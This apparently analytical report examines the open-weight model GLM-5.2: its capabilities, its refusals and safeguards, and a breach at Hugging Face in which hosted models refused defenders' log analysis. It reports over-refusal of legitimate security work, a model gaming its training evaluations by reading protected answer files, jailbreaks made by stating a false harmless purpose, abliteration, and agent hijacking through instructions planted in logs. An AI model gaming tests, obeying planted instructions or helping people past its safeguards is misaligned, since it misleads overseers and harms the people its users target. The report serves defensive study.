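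Sacks has a good argument on log analysis. Blocking this work on Claude does little to stop attackers, who can download GLM-5.2, a model that rarely refused in the British government's tests. It also stops defenders from using a model they already pay for, which may lead them to switch providers.

Anthropic accepts much of the same reasoning. Its rules allow Fable 5 to look for software flaws that other widely available models can find, because defenders gain more from this than attackers do. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to any technique that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools. The administration in which Sacks had served decided to take Fable 5 off the market because of the Amazon report, which was a weak reason by that standard.

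The argument is much weaker for tasks that Chinese models cannot yet do as well as American ones. If Mythos 5 can find flaws that no downloadable model can, limiting that ability makes those flaws harder for attackers to find. Sacks's rule would allow such a limit, but the phrase "only making ourselves less competitive" does not account for this case. The rule would also loosen American limits each time a Chinese company released a stronger model, whether or not the release was safe.

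The breach is evidence for strict limits, because the models that caused it were running without OpenAI's usual classifiers. An attacker with the same models and no classifiers could presumably do similar damage on purpose. Providers of hosted models can also watch for misuse and cut off an account, which nobody can do once a model is running on an attacker's computers.

Hugging Face took a more moderate position than Sacks. It wrote in its disclosure that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before a breach.

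The company's leaders were blunter. According to Forlini, chief executive Clément Delangue told Fortune that a company under attack cannot rely on tools that refuse to look at malicious code or that put its account at risk. The worry about accounts is reasonable, because a company that loses its account during a breach also loses the model for all its other work. In the September article, Wolf called for open-weight models made specifically for defence. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so its leaders had a commercial reason to argue for them, but the refusals they described were real.

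### Can verified access solve the problem?

Under verified access, a provider checks who a customer is and what security work they do, then relaxes some guardrails for that customer. The checks give the provider information that is missing from the text of a request. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such programmes before the breach.

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to daily.dev, individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for whole teams, and researchers doing more advanced work could join an invitation-only tier. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for defenders, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. TechTrenches notes that this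 version refuses fewer requests and can take apart compiled programs, which is useful for studying malware.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, was free and open to applications in mid-July, but it covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Membership might therefore have unblocked Hugging Face's requests on Opus, but not on Fable 5. Anthropic had also given a few dozen organisations access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, a separate programme for securing important software.

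OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its programme, which suggests the company was not in it at the time of the breach. OpenAI also offered to help Hugging Face's staff use its models to improve their defences, and urged other defenders to apply. By then, Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to put together a first account of the attack. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had applied to Anthropic's programme.

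Some time before the breach, Helton got approval from Anthropic "a few days" after registering. Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered three levels of access with different target times, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
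| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | None |

Two days is quick for an identity check, but the agents were in Hugging Face's production systems for only about two and a half days. On most business plans, an administrator also has to switch on access for the right people after approval. A company that wants to rely on verified access should therefore apply well before it needs it. It is unclear how long OpenAI takes to approve an application.

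Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work after a defender has approval. Ordinary approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that investigates breaches for clients needs a separate approval, which Anthropic aims to grant in about a week. Hugging Face was using outside forensic specialists.

Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, unless they have an exemption. An attack log can contain many working passwords and keys. One benefit of using GLM-5.2 was that Hugging Face kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on its own computers, which is not possible with a hosted model, even with verified access.

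PromptArmor, a security company, doubts that the programmes would have solved Hugging Face's problem, partly because they often cover only some of a provider's models. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, which trains security professionals, put it more strongly: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A detailed review of the breach that Lee co-wrote gives similar advice. Lee's advice seems right for the first hours of an emergency, when a defender cannot wait for a provider to fix a mistaken block. But a company that already has approval may get better results from a stronger hosted model, so it makes sense both to seek approval in advance and to have a tested fallback model ready.

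### Have the safeguards changed since?

Anthropic has greatly broadened its exceptions. Before October, its programme had one level of access and excluded the company's most capable models. It now lists incident response as a permitted use and includes the newer Mythos models, starting with Mythos 5.1. Fable is still excluded, but this matters less now that approved defenders can use Mythos. A team in Hugging Face's position today could apply in advance and get a more capable model than the ones that refused in July. The programme's page does not link these changes to the breach.

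It is less clear whether anything has changed for defenders without approval. Anthropic has narrowed Fable 5's biology classifiers to block far fewer harmless requests, and in June it promised to keep refining its cyber classifiers. But under the October rules, users are still expected to apply for approval if Claude blocks their security work, which suggests that wrongful blocks remain common enough to need a standard procedure.

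OpenAI's best-documented changes since July are to its own tests, where it tightened controls on its research systems. For outside users, it has kept the approach it had before the breach. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes a policy of releasing the company's cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers. He also acknowledges that other companies have since released open-weight models with cyber capabilities.

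## How capable is GLM-5.2?

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it, but the best American hosted models were clearly ahead. US government testers found it about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one from four months earlier. Z.ai and some private testers ranked it higher. Few of the tests resemble the log analysis GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face, which was probably easier than most of the tests. Newer Chinese models have overtaken it.

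### What kind of model is it?

GLM-5.2 reads and writes only text. Z.ai released its weights on 16 June 2026 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. The model card of a compressed version, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion. The higher figure may include an extra layer that helps the model write faster.

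GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of these parameters, or roughly 5%, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). It has a mixture-of-experts design. Many of its layers contain a large set of small networks called experts, and for each token, a component called a router picks only a few experts in each of these layers.

GLM-5.2 is much cheaper to run than its size suggests, because the amount of calculation depends mostly on the active parameters. Activating only some of the parameters doesn't save memory in the same way, since the next token may need different experts.

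GLM-5.2 accepts up to 1 million tokens of input, five times as many as its predecessor, GLM-5.1. Inputs this long normally require a lot of computation because of attention, the step in which a model calculates how much each earlier token matters for the current one. Standard attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. A text of 100 tokens needs about 5,000 comparisons in each layer, and a text of 1 million tokens needs about 500 billion.

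GLM-5.2 reduces this computation with sparse attention, using a method from another Chinese company, DeepSeek. A small component called an indexer quickly scores the earlier tokens for relevance, and the model applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. If it kept 2,000 of them, the last token in a million-token text would need 2,000 full comparisons instead of almost a million.

The indexer still has to score every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in a very long text. Z.ai added IndexShare, which uses one indexer for every four layers instead of one for each. Z.ai reports that this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the input is 1 million tokens long. Like any sparse method, this one can skip a token that turns out to matter.

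Long inputs are useful for log analysis because related entries can be far apart. An attacker might steal a password on Saturday and use it on Sunday, thousands of entries later. A model that reads the log in short, separate chunks could easily miss the connection.

Even so, Hugging Face's full log would probably not have fitted into one input. Dividing 1 million tokens among about 17,600 actions leaves 57 tokens per action, enough for a short command but not a long payload. GLM-5.1 would have had room for only 11 tokens per action. Hugging Face used analysis agents, which can split up a log and share notes, but a longer input would still have let each agent process more of the attack at once.

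It is less clear how well GLM-5.2 uses such long inputs. In a launch post quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, Z.ai wrote that a million-token input is "easy to claim, but much harder to keep reliable". Z.ai says it solved this problem, but the government tests described below did not directly check whether the model can find and connect facts across a million tokens.

### What did the US government's tests find?

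The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The first recovered action in the attack on Hugging Face dates from 9 July, so the attack could not have influenced the results.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It used an 8-bit version, which stores each parameter in half the usual space and seems to be what Z.ai offers customers. To check that the compression had not weakened the model, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Hugging Face's copy may have been more heavily compressed, which could have made it slightly weaker than CAISI's.

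The main scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) are below, in per cent. Mythos Preview is the model Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April.

| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Hacking | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Programming | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
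| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench is a different test from ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were taking. It uses 41 recent flaws in Google's V8 JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of up to 16 steps, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% means that it completed about a fifth of the available steps, not that it fully exploited a fifth of the flaws.

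CTF-Archive consists of difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. CAISI's scores are less precise here than on ExploitBench. The nine-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is only about twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), so the true gap could be much smaller. The 17-point gap on ExploitBench is about twelve times its standard error.

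PortBench, an unpublished benchmark created by CAISI, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, then uses hidden tests to check whether the new version works. GLM-5.2 did far worse on it than the American models and about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which scored 43.8%.

GLM-5.2 came closest to the American models in science and mathematics. On three sets of advanced high-school mathematics problems, all four models scored at least 95%, but these tests are too easy to show how the best models compare. GLM-5.2's scores also depended on a special prompt from Z.ai, without which they were 5–10% lower.

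### How does CAISI's scale work?

CAISI combines the results into a single ability score with item response theory, a method that researchers originally developed for human exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Expressed in CAISI's points, the chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

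As in chess ratings, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, which 400 more points would raise to 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. The same increase would raise a 10% chance to about 53%, and a 90% chance to about 99%.

If all the CTF-Archive puzzles were equally hard, GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 would be worth about 227 points, and Opus 4.8's lead about 64.

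CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models to calculate the overall score, on which GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In a separate calculation for hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

The single-score method assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every task, but GLM-5.2 is about as good as Opus 4.8 at answering science questions and much worse at rewriting programs. As an agent for long programming jobs, it is probably less capable than the comparison with GPT-5.2 suggests.

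In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion about hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a technically skilled beginner could solve to ones that need an expert, and GLM-5.2 had five attempts at each.

GLM-5.2 did less well in a long simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or struggled to sustain a long plan. The network had no active defenders, so the steps it completed might have been harder in a real company.

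GLM-5.2 was cheaper than its American equivalents. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

The agreement between the two institutes is good evidence because they used different hacking tasks. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

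### Why do other rankings put it higher?

Z.ai claimed at launch that GLM-5.2 performed roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. Opus 4.7 came out in April, so this would put GLM-5.2 about two months behind Anthropic. Z.ai's reported results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well agents complete tasks through a command line, give the claim some support. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 85.0.

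CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on CAISI's unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's claim.

The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models and third among all available models on version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The limit to available models may have affected its overall rank, because Anthropic had suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 four days before the release of GLM-5.2's weights.

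The most striking result came from Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in software. Semgrep asked models to find places where an application lets one user see another's data. For example, a customer might open invoice 1041 on a website, change the number in the address to 1042 and see someone else's invoice, because the application doesn't check whether the customer is allowed to see it. Such flaws are hard to find because the check is missing, so there may be no suspicious line of code to notice.

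Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), published on 22 June, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 39%. Its results table gives Claude Code 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but its text gives Claude Code 32%, which is close to the average of those two figures. This may be why news articles report different margins for GLM-5.2's win.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model finds). A model that reports one real flaw and misses many others has perfect precision but low recall, so its F1 score is low.

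Semgrep warned that its June result came from one run of one task, and a later test supports the warning. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), published in August, GLM-5.2 scored only 26.8%, although its weights had not changed. Opus 4.8 scored 23.6%, Opus 4.7 scored 36.4%, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5 scored 65.6%. GLM-5.2's lead in June now looks like weak evidence that it is better than Claude even at this task.

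#### Contaminated tests

One likely reason these rankings disagree is contamination. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, which lets the model answer partly from memory. Contamination is hard to rule out for GLM-5.2 because Z.ai has not disclosed the model's training data.

The results of CAISI's two programming tests fit this explanation. SWE-Bench Verified is public, and its problems come from well-known projects whose fixes anyone can look up. GPT-5.5's odds of success were only 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on that test, but about five times as high on PortBench, which is unpublished. But PortBench involves rewriting a whole program, which is a different and probably longer job than fixing one bug, so contamination may explain only part of the difference. American models may also have been trained on the public answers.

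Other open-weight models show the same pattern. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* put open-weight models 4–6 months behind the best closed ones (those whose weights are not released) on public tests, but 8–10 months behind on private tests.

A model can also find the answers during the test. As Semgrep points out, Z.ai disclosed that GLM-5.2 did this more than its predecessor during training, reading protected evaluation files and downloading reference solutions. Z.ai built a guard against this, but testers who leave answers within the model's reach may still get inflated scores.

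Contamination is a less likely explanation for Semgrep's results. The company audited its own benchmark on the most complex of its code collections, and *Grounded or Gamed?* reports that none of the models examined were gaming the test.

#### Different tools around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that selects the model's input and runs its tool calls. In Semgrep's June test, GPT-5.5 scored 20% in an ordinary coding tool and 61% in Semgrep's own harness, which finds the places where such flaws could occur and points the model to them. That 41-point gap is much larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude.

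Semgrep gave both models the same instructions but ran GLM-5.2 in a simple harness and Claude in Anthropic's own, so its test compared two combinations of model and harness. CAISI's comparison is fairer because it used the same basic agent software for all the models. A developer can get higher scores than CAISI did by tuning the harness to its own model, and a customer who does the same may too.

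#### Safeguards on or off

Like OpenAI in its own test, CAISI tested versions of the American models without classifiers or other outside safeguards, to measure the most they could do. Its table therefore compares Opus 4.8 with GLM-5.2 only when Opus answers, but Opus often didn't answer Hugging Face's requests.

Semgrep appears to have tested the ordinary commercial products. Safeguards could have lowered the American models' scores, although Semgrep does not mention any refusals. For a security team without special access, a test with the safeguards on is more useful, if it uses the kind of material the team will send the model.

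### Do any of the tests resemble forensic analysis?

The closest match to Hugging Face's log is probably a benchmark from Graphistry, which makes data exploration software. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) describes it as a test of cybersecurity investigation and reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models. Axios gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how close the results were or how much the test resembled the log.

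AISI's short tasks include cryptography and reverse engineering, which are both relevant to decoding payloads. But AISI published the results by difficulty, not by skill, so GLM-5.2 could be better or worse at these two than its overall score suggests.

Semgrep's test measures how well a model finds software flaws, which, like reading logs, requires picking out a few important items from a lot of material. In August, 83% of the flaws that GLM-5.2 reported were real, but it found only 16% of the real ones. If it were equally accurate on logs, most of the stolen credentials it listed for Hugging Face would have been real, but the company could not have assumed that the list was complete. GLM-5.2 may well do better on logs, because a stolen password usually leaves some trace there, while a missing check leaves nothing in the code to notice.

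The hacking tests are mostly harder than the work Hugging Face's investigators had to do. ExploitBench requires a model to invent an attack on one of the world's most closely examined programs. The investigators already had a record of the attack, and the scrambling they had to undo was simple. GLM-5.2's large deficit on ExploitBench therefore probably mattered little for this job. A model as capable as Opus 4.6 was likely good enough to decode the payloads, provided it didn't refuse to read them.

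### Where does GLM-5.2 stand in December 2026?

GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model for about six weeks. On 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, and it planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the new model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores on ExploitBench of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, whose score was slightly higher than in CAISI's own report. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

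Both models were still far behind the best American ones, which reached step 28.5 on average. The American models also completed full attacks, in which they ran code of their choice, on about 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Kimi K3 got its score without completing a full attack on any of them.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights to allow for safety testing. According to Z.ai's launch post, quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from further training. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. If so, the July tests understated what the underlying model could do with more training.

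Anthropic's researchers also found a large improvement. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but in September CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. GLM-5.3 did not improve on every security task. In Semgrep's August test, it scored 23.8%, three points below GLM-5.2, though Semgrep thought the difference might be due to chance.

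Moonshot then took the lead in general ability with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

Scores on this index are easy to misread because Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3 a score of 60, which is higher than the scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5, but these scores almost certainly come from different versions of the index.

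To avoid this problem, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Raschka, an AI researcher, took each open-weight model's score and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newest Claude model, Fable 5.2, led with 368.

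The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so a figure from launch day looks better than one from a month later. Raschka also left out unreleased models, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

The gap seems to be wider in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The publication list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to 16 October and gives an earlier estimate of four months for general ability.

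| Estimate | Ability | Leading open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Not specified | 4 |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

These estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap in hacking grew between July and October. The gap may have narrowed since Epoch AI's October figure, which predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that this model is strong at software security.

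GLM-5.2 is now further behind than any of the current leaders in the table. If CAISI's comparisons are right, it is about as capable overall as the best American models were a year ago, and about as good at hacking as they were ten months ago. It could still do the analysis it did in July, but a defender choosing an open-weight model today has stronger options. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest overall, but at 3 trillion parameters it is four times the size of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2, so a team that already runs the older model could probably run the newer one on the same computers.

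## Does a freely downloadable model like this help attackers as much as defenders?

GLM-5.2 rarely refuses security work, and no outside company can see what people do with their own copy. Both attackers and defenders benefit from this. So far, the evidence that it helps defenders is stronger, because Hugging Face's investigation is well documented and no confirmed attack using GLM-5.2 seems to have become public. But criminals who run the model privately leave few signs of it, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

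The balance probably shifts towards attackers as open-weight models improve. Reading an attack log takes less skill than breaking into a well-defended company, so GLM-5.2 could read the logs for the defender in July even though it was well behind the best models at hacking. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is much closer to the best models at hacking.

### How often did GLM-5.2 refuse harmful requests?

In its July assessment, CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its abilities. It wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, including developing exploits, sabotaging systems and evading common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests.

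CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used whichever worked best on each model, but GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. CAISI also checked how much relevant detail each answer contained, since a model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer. The best jailbreak usually made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when the request did not mention a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, in which a model builds an attack on Google's V8 engine, and counted how many messages it completed, up to a limit of 300, before it refused or a safeguard stopped it. GLM-5.2 did not refuse during any of the ten tasks.

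Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still accept all ten about 6% of the time. One that refuses half would do so only about once in a thousand tries, so GLM-5.2 almost certainly accepts most of this work.

GLM-5.2 seems to react to stated bad intentions more than to dangerous work. This gives little protection against real attackers, who can avoid stating their intentions. It also helps explain why the model was so useful to Hugging Face, whose requests contained dangerous material but had a legitimate purpose.

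CAISI also asked the models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI measured willingness and detail but not accuracy, so some of the detailed answers may have been wrong.

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any classifiers switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights with no outside safeguards. It did not test Z.ai's own hosted service, which may block more. The tests fairly compare what an attacker can get, but they do not show how much of the difference comes from how each company trained its model.

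### Why could misuse be easier than the tests suggest?

CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried to get around the refusals only by changing the prompt. Someone who has the weights can change the model itself, for example through abliteration, which alters the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. CAISI did not test an abliterated version, so its refusal rates are weak evidence of how often one would refuse.

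Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face's own site offers thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May that found safeguards quick and easy to remove.

An attacker may not need an altered copy. In tests, AISI got past the occasional refusals of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again a few times. If a model refuses a request four times out of five and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A provider might notice a customer repeating a forbidden request ten times, but nobody monitors a self-hosted model for this unless its user chooses to.

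AISI points out that developers permanently lose several ways to limit misuse once they release a model's weights. The table compares the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users can sometimes get around them | Users can remove them |
| Classifiers | The provider can check every request | They work only if the user installs them |
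| Monitoring | The provider can look for misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Bans | The provider can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Repairs | The provider can fix a weakness for everyone | Old copies keep the weakness |
| Withdrawal | The provider can take the model offline | Existing copies still work |

Safeguards on hosted models also fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike the developer of a downloadable model, xAI and Google can then repair the model everyone is using.

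### What did SaferAI find?

SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

The hacking result agrees with CAISI's results on its ten exploit tasks. In biology, SaferAI found fewer refusals than CAISI, probably because CAISI chose its questions for being sensitive, while SaferAI's dual-use tasks may look like ordinary science.

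SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. The hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 needs some caution because Opus kept refusing the benchmark and so did not complete it.

Researchers could measure how much GLM-5.2 helps beginners by giving the same task to two groups of them, one with GLM-5.2 and one with only a search engine, and comparing how many in each group succeed. The difference is often called uplift, and refusal rates and benchmark scores do not measure it. Uplift could be small if beginners do not understand the model's answers or cannot carry out the practical steps. It could also be larger than a benchmark suggests, because a person can help a model that gets stuck.

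Henry Papadatos of SaferAI summed up the findings by saying, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." This is a good point about criminals with little technical skill, who may get more from a slightly weaker model that always answers than from a stronger one they have to trick. Before a release, a developer can set out which dangers it will test for and what it will do about them, but Z.ai published no such safety framework for GLM-5.2.

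### Can attackers hijack a defender's agents?

Agent hijacking means planting instructions in material that an agent reads so that it works for someone else. This is a particular concern for breach investigators because the attacker wrote much of the material they have to analyse. For example, an attacker could hide a sentence in a payload telling any AI that reads the log to skip the next hundred entries. If this worked, the investigators would get a report that looked complete but omitted the most important events.

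CAISI tested for hijacking in a simulated office, where agents used tools to work with invented emails, calendar events and documents. It planted instructions in this material to try to make the agents carry out four harmful tasks. It started with 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, task and type of material, CAISI picked the attack that worked best in one set of scenarios and measured its success in another, so that a lucky result would not distort the findings. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

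CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American ones. This test is less informative than the first because it covered only one harmful task and one type of material, with five runs. The American models again had whatever outside safeguards their developers normally provide, which may have helped them.

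These are good results for GLM-5.2, but a defender should not rely on them too much. Attackers who know a company uses GLM-5.2 can download the same model and practise hijacking it for as long as they like without anyone noticing. CAISI's scenarios also involved office work, and a model may be easier or harder to hijack when it is reading thousands of lines of attack records. A defender can reduce the danger by letting the analysis agents read copies of the records but not change anything or use live passwords.

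### Have criminals used GLM-5.2?

No confirmed attack using GLM-5.2 seems to have been made public, but criminals took an interest in the model soon after its release. In June, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. Some had gotten the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Others got around the limits just by writing, "I want to protect my company from brute-force attacks."

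The forum users succeeded by stating a harmless purpose instead of their malicious one. This fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 helps with exploits when the user doesn't mention a malicious purpose. CAISI also found that public jailbreaks rarely worked, but it tested them on requests that openly stated a malicious purpose.

The forum posts are evidence that hackers tried the model, but not that they broke into anything with it. Baker also thought that much of the AI-written malware in real attacks was not very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. They may find GLM-5.2 more useful for simpler crimes. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that the model could write phishing emails and fraud scripts, so criminals would not have to buy special hacking models or stolen access to hosted ones.

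An automated attack on Taiwan's government in August is not evidence that criminals have used GLM-5.2. Researchers at Dream found that the attacker had used open-source AI agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Axios does not name the model. The software that runs an agent can be open source even if the model behind it is a hosted one.

The newer and more capable GLM-5.3 also had no serious attack publicly linked to it by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released its weights, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (reported by Blanco, 2026, in *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

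It does weaken the case somewhat, particularly the predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to discover it and identify the model. Investigators who find a malicious program usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

Misuse of hosted models is also more likely to become public. Anthropic can see how customers use its models, so it has been able to publish reports on criminals and spies who used Claude. Z.ai could not write a similar report about private copies of GLM-5.2. Even if criminals came to prefer open-weight models, most well-documented cases might still involve hosted ones.

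### Do defenders need open models because attackers ignore guardrails?

Hugging Face's leaders, Clément Delangue and Thomas Wolf, think guardrails hold back defenders more than attackers. They argue that attackers can bypass guardrails or use a model that has none, while defenders who follow the rules have to accept a refusal. In their view, defenders therefore need capable models that no provider can block. According to The Next Web, Delangue also says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

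This is a strong argument for defenders to keep a copy of GLM-5.2 or a similar model ready. GLM-5.2's weights are already public, so attackers can use them whether or not defenders do. It is a much weaker argument for releasing the weights of ever more capable models, since each release could give attackers an ability they did not have before.

#### Do attackers already have equal tools?

The attackers at Hugging Face had better tools than the defenders, but only because, as Uren points out, OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards to measure what they could do. Criminals cannot get OpenAI to do this for them. To use its best models, they need fake accounts, stolen access keys or jailbreaks, and OpenAI may still catch them.

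Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk of getting caught was a serious obstacle for attackers. Providers of hosted models keep logs that could later expose an attacker's methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed this risk because attackers can run it on their own computers. Saxe expects a black market in access to such models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords.

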